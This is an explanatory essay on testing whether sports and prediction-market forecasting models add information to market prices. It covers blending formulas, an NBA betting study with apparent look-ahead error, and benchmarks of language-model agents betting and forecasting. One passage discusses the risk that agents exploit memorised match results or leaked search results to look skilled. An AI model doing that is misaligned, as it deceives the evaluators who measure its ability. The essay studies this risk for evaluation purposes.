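Whether a forecasting model is more accurate than the market price, whether it adds information to the price, and whether betting on it makes a profit are separate questions that can have different answers. For example, the Bradley–Terry model of team strength is clearly less accurate than NBA moneylines, but mixing a little of it into the price might still improve the forecast.

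### Testing for information the price lacks

The usual test adds the model's forecast to the calibration regression of results on prices:

Y = a + b × price + c × model

If the price already reflects everything useful in the model, c is zero. A positive c means the model adds information, even if it forecasts worse than the price on its own. The model's forecast and the price must date from the same moment.

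A simpler version blends the two forecasts with weights that add up to one:

blend = price + w × (model − price)

The weight that gives the blend the best Brier score is

w = ½ × (1 − G/D)

where G is the model's Brier score minus the price's, and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. A less accurate model therefore adds information as long as G is smaller than D. Suppose the price scores 0.200, the model scores 0.203, and the two always differ by eight percentage points. D is 0.0064, the best weight on the model is 27 percent, and the blend scores 0.1995. If G were also 0.0064, the best weight would be zero.

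The standard error of w is roughly √(B/(nD)), where B is the price's Brier score and n is the number of games. In this example it is 0.16 after a full NBA regular season, so even a true weight of 0.27 would often be hard to distinguish from chance.

The weight also determines the profit before costs. A bettor who trades at the fair price, and buys more contracts the further the model's forecast is from that price, earns w × D per game on average. Here that is about 2 cents per contract, less than the roughly 2.5 cents that the average NBA margin costs on a 50-cent contract, so the model loses money even though it adds information.

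### How a less accurate model can make money

Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that bettors can profit without a better forecast than the bookmaker's. A bookmaker has to quote a price on every game, while a bettor chooses which side to take. The bettor gains whenever the model's estimate is on the same side of the price as the true probability, however far the estimate is from that probability.

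Suppose every home team has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the price is 54 cents in half the games and 46 cents in the other half. A model's forecast is exactly right in half the games and ten points too high or too low in the rest, and its errors are unrelated to the price's. The model's root-mean-square error is about seven points, and the price's is four. The table shows the games priced at 54 cents, and the games priced at 46 cents mirror them.

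| Model's probability for home team | Share of games | Bet | Cost of contract | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | Home team | 54 cents | −4 cents |
| 50% | 50% | Away team | 46 cents | +4 cents |
| 40% | 25% | Away team | 46 cents | +4 cents |

The average profit is 2 cents per contract. If the model had instead erred in the same direction as the price but by more, giving 60 percent whenever the price was 54 cents and 40 percent whenever it was 46, the bets would have lost 4 cents each on average. Hubáček and Šír therefore propose training models to make errors unrelated to the market's, instead of training them only for accuracy.

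They mostly leave out the margin, on the grounds that it only shifts the profit by a separate amount, but that amount often cancels the whole profit. A 5.1 percent margin turns the 2-cent gain above into a loss of about 0.4 cents. Betting only when the model and the price differ by more than ten points returns 3.4 percent after the margin, as the last row of the table shows.

A less accurate model can make money with small, equal stakes and still ruin a bettor who uses its probabilities to set stakes. In that last row, the model gives the away team a 60 percent chance, so the bet appears to have an expected return of 24 percent. The Kelly criterion would then stake 22.6 percent of the bankroll, when the right stake for the true 50 percent chance is 3.2 percent. Every such bet has a positive expected profit, but staking 22.6 percent each time would shrink the bankroll by about 2 percent per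 bet in the long run.

### An NBA model that includes the price

A 2026 NBA study in the journal *Information* combined market prices with team statistics, recent form and shot-location maps. The researchers trained a neural network on seasons up to 2022, used 2023 for validation, and simulated bets on 2024. They bet when the model's expected return was at least 10 percent, and staked 30 percent of the Kelly amount, up to €100. Starting from €100, the moneyline bankroll grew substantially. Spread bets broke even or lost slightly, and bets on total points gained little.

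The model used closing odds as an input, and the simulated bets apparently paid out at those same odds. A bettor would have had to run the model and place the bet in the last moments before the game. The odds included the bookmaker's margin, but the simulation assumed that every bet went through in full, with no stake limits or price changes. The researchers call the returns an upper bound.

The reported win rate and model accuracy are stronger reasons to doubt the result than costs are. The researchers attribute the growth to more than 1,000 bets, about 60 percent of which won, frequently at odds between 5 and 10. If closing prices are calibrated, a team at odds of 5.00 wins about 19 percent of the time. If half the bets were at those odds, the other half would have had to win every time for the overall win rate to reach about 60 percent. The researchers also report that their model without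 market data separated winners from losers much better than closing moneylines did. A model that good should have beaten the point spread as well, since both bets depend on how much better one team is than the other.

Look-ahead error would explain all this. The researchers say they used only pre-game information, but they list the two teams' box scores (the statistics of a game) among the network's inputs, and they describe removing post-game statistics only for a simpler logistic regression model. The simpler model's results are believable for one that mostly repeats the price. It had a Brier score of 0.199 and turned €100 into €80, with a 95 percent interval from €54 to €122. Over the 13 seasons from 2012 to 2024, it finished with an average of €93.

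The study also concludes that bookmakers misprice games, because teams in most price ranges won less often than the odds implied. But it used raw implied probabilities, which the bookmaker's margin inflates.

### Language models bet on a soccer season

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had five language models bet through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each model worked as an agent, writing and running its own programs, with match results from 1993 and player statistics from 2008. On each of 120 matchdays it was given the closing odds, bet on match results or on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, and then received the results. It had to bet every matchday but could stake as little as a penny.

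Bookmakers' margins on these matches ranged from 2 to 7 percent, and the researchers chose odds near the middle, with a margin of 5.3 percent. A bettor without skill loses 5.0 percent of the money staked at those odds. The researchers ran each model through the season five times, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000.

| Model | Average change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus the market's |
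|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six went bankrupt. Every model forecast worse than the market on the bets it placed (last column). This does not mean they were worse across all matches, because agents bet where they disagree with the price, which is where a mistaken forecast does the most harm.

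Some of the losses had little to do with forecasting. One Kimi run accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98 percent of its remaining bankroll, on Burnley against Luton. In 22 runs the agent had no general method for newly promoted clubs such as Luton, which had not played in the top division since 1992. Agents also made familiar backtesting mistakes. Most found strategies that were profitable in early backtests and then lost money with them, and in seven runs match results leaked into the agent's own tests or predictions.

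The researchers also gave the task to people. One with two years' experience of soccer modeling spent up to a week on it, designed about 260 variables, kept fewer than ten, and gained 5.1 percent from 39 bets. That person's own probabilities implied a 38 percent chance of losing money over those bets. A single season is too short to show that the human had an advantage, or to rank the two best language models. Developers have since released stronger models.

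Grady and colleagues worry that the models had seen the results, because the season ended before the cutoff of every model's training data. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but still bet according to its statistical model. The researchers had told agents to follow a rule-based strategy or lose their bankroll. They saw no agent using its memory to cheat, but subtler cheating would be hard to spot. The season was unusually high-scoring and had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97, and an agent that remembered this could build a model that expects few draws.

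Such knowledge could only have helped the agents, so it does not explain their losses. But it could explain a profit made by a newer model on the same season.

### Two ways the answer leaks

A language model asked to forecast 2024 games may have trained on the match reports, whereas a team-strength model fitted to results up to 2022 contains no information about them. Developers publish a cutoff date for training data, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that it is only a guide. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since October newspapers had discussed a November meeting. Testing a model only on games played after its release is safer, because it cannot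 have trained on them.

The other leak is through web search. A tester can limit a search to pages published before a game, but websites update pages without changing their dates, so a preview can become a report with the final score under its original date. Search rankings also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021.

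Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how often date-filtered searches leak outcomes, using 60 prediction-market questions, 44 of them about sports or culture. After the questions had settled, they repeated their searches with a filter for pages published before the forecast date. An AI judge found that the results nearly gave away the answer to 43, 60 and 92 percent of the questions with three different search services. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with results from the leakiest service and 0.224 with results saved before the events.

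Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, tried to close the search leak with a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Searches return only posts written before a cutoff at least a day before the market closes. The archive doesn't prevent leaks from training data, so the researchers used nine models released before the test period. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them on 216 Polymarket questions. The best model's score fell from 0.234 without search to 0.179 with it.

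Across eight models, searching helped most on sports questions, where it corrected 16 more forecasts than it spoiled. On entertainment questions it spoiled 31 more than it corrected, because the models treated fans' enthusiasm for a song as evidence that it would top the charts.

However, Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions, keeping only those where an AI judge found strong evidence in the archive for the actual result. This look-ahead error makes searching the archive look more useful than it would be on a random set of questions. The archive also omits posts with few votes, and some votes may date from after the cutoff. The main results compare each model with and without the archive, so they do not show whether any model beat the market price.

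### Blending language models with the price

Tao and colleagues avoided both leaks by starting before the questions were decided. Every two days from September 14, 2026, they recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. After the questions settled, they gave the saved results to four models released before the start date, leaving out any that showed the question's own market price.

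All four models trailed the market. At the last date before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176, while the models' scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244. Betting a dollar on the model's side whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five points, and holding the bet to settlement, lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar, though the intervals are wide enough to include a profit of 19 cents or more.

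More than half of the forecasts concerned match winners, point spreads or total scores. The models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on these, and almost all of the overall gap came from other subjects, such as album sales. Sports previews often quote sportsbook odds, which the filter may not have removed, so the models may have been close to the market partly because they had read those odds. They also made mistakes that a bookmaker would not, as when Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 result for news of the Philadelphia Eagles' upcoming game against the Tennessee Titans.

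Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found by contrast that a blend of their system's forecast and the market price was more accurate than the price alone. In their system, several copies of a language model search the news independently, and another copy reconciles their forecasts. The researchers tested it on 322 prediction markets that settled in April and May 2025, with five forecast dates for each. The questions covered politics, economics and technology, but not sports. The system alone was less accurate than the market, but a regression on both forecasts gave the system's forecast a third of the weight (95 percent interval 12 to 47 percent).

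The table compares the two tests. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores and the formula for w, except for the 33 percent, which is the researchers' own estimate.

| Test | Model | Market | Blend | Typical gap between model and price | Best weight on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, all dates | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 16 points | about 2% |
| Tao and colleagues, last date | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 18 points | below zero |
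| Alur and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 21 points | 33% |

The model scores from Tao and colleagues are for the average of the four models, which has a weight of 20 percent in their blend.

With only 144 settled questions, the weight at the last date has a standard error of about 0.19, so Tao and colleagues cannot rule out that the models add a little. The markets in the other test may also have been easier to improve on, since some had traded as few as 5,000 contracts.

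Leaked information is another possible explanation. Alur and colleagues tested past questions with live search, and estimated that 1.65 percent of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing suspect results barely changed the system's score, but they ran that check on a different set of questions. Even a small leak raises the model's weight, because the price can't reflect the leaked information. In a live test, where leaks were impossible, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the test covered only 64 markets.

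Neither test shows whether a language model adds information to an NBA price. Tao and colleagues report blends for all subjects together, and Alur and colleagues left sports out. Forecasts of NBA games would probably differ from the price by much less than 20 percentage points. If the typical gap were five percentage points and the best blend gave the model a third of the weight, a live test would need about 2,900 games to put that weight two standard errors above zero. That would take more than two NBA seasons, and the model would be out of date by then.
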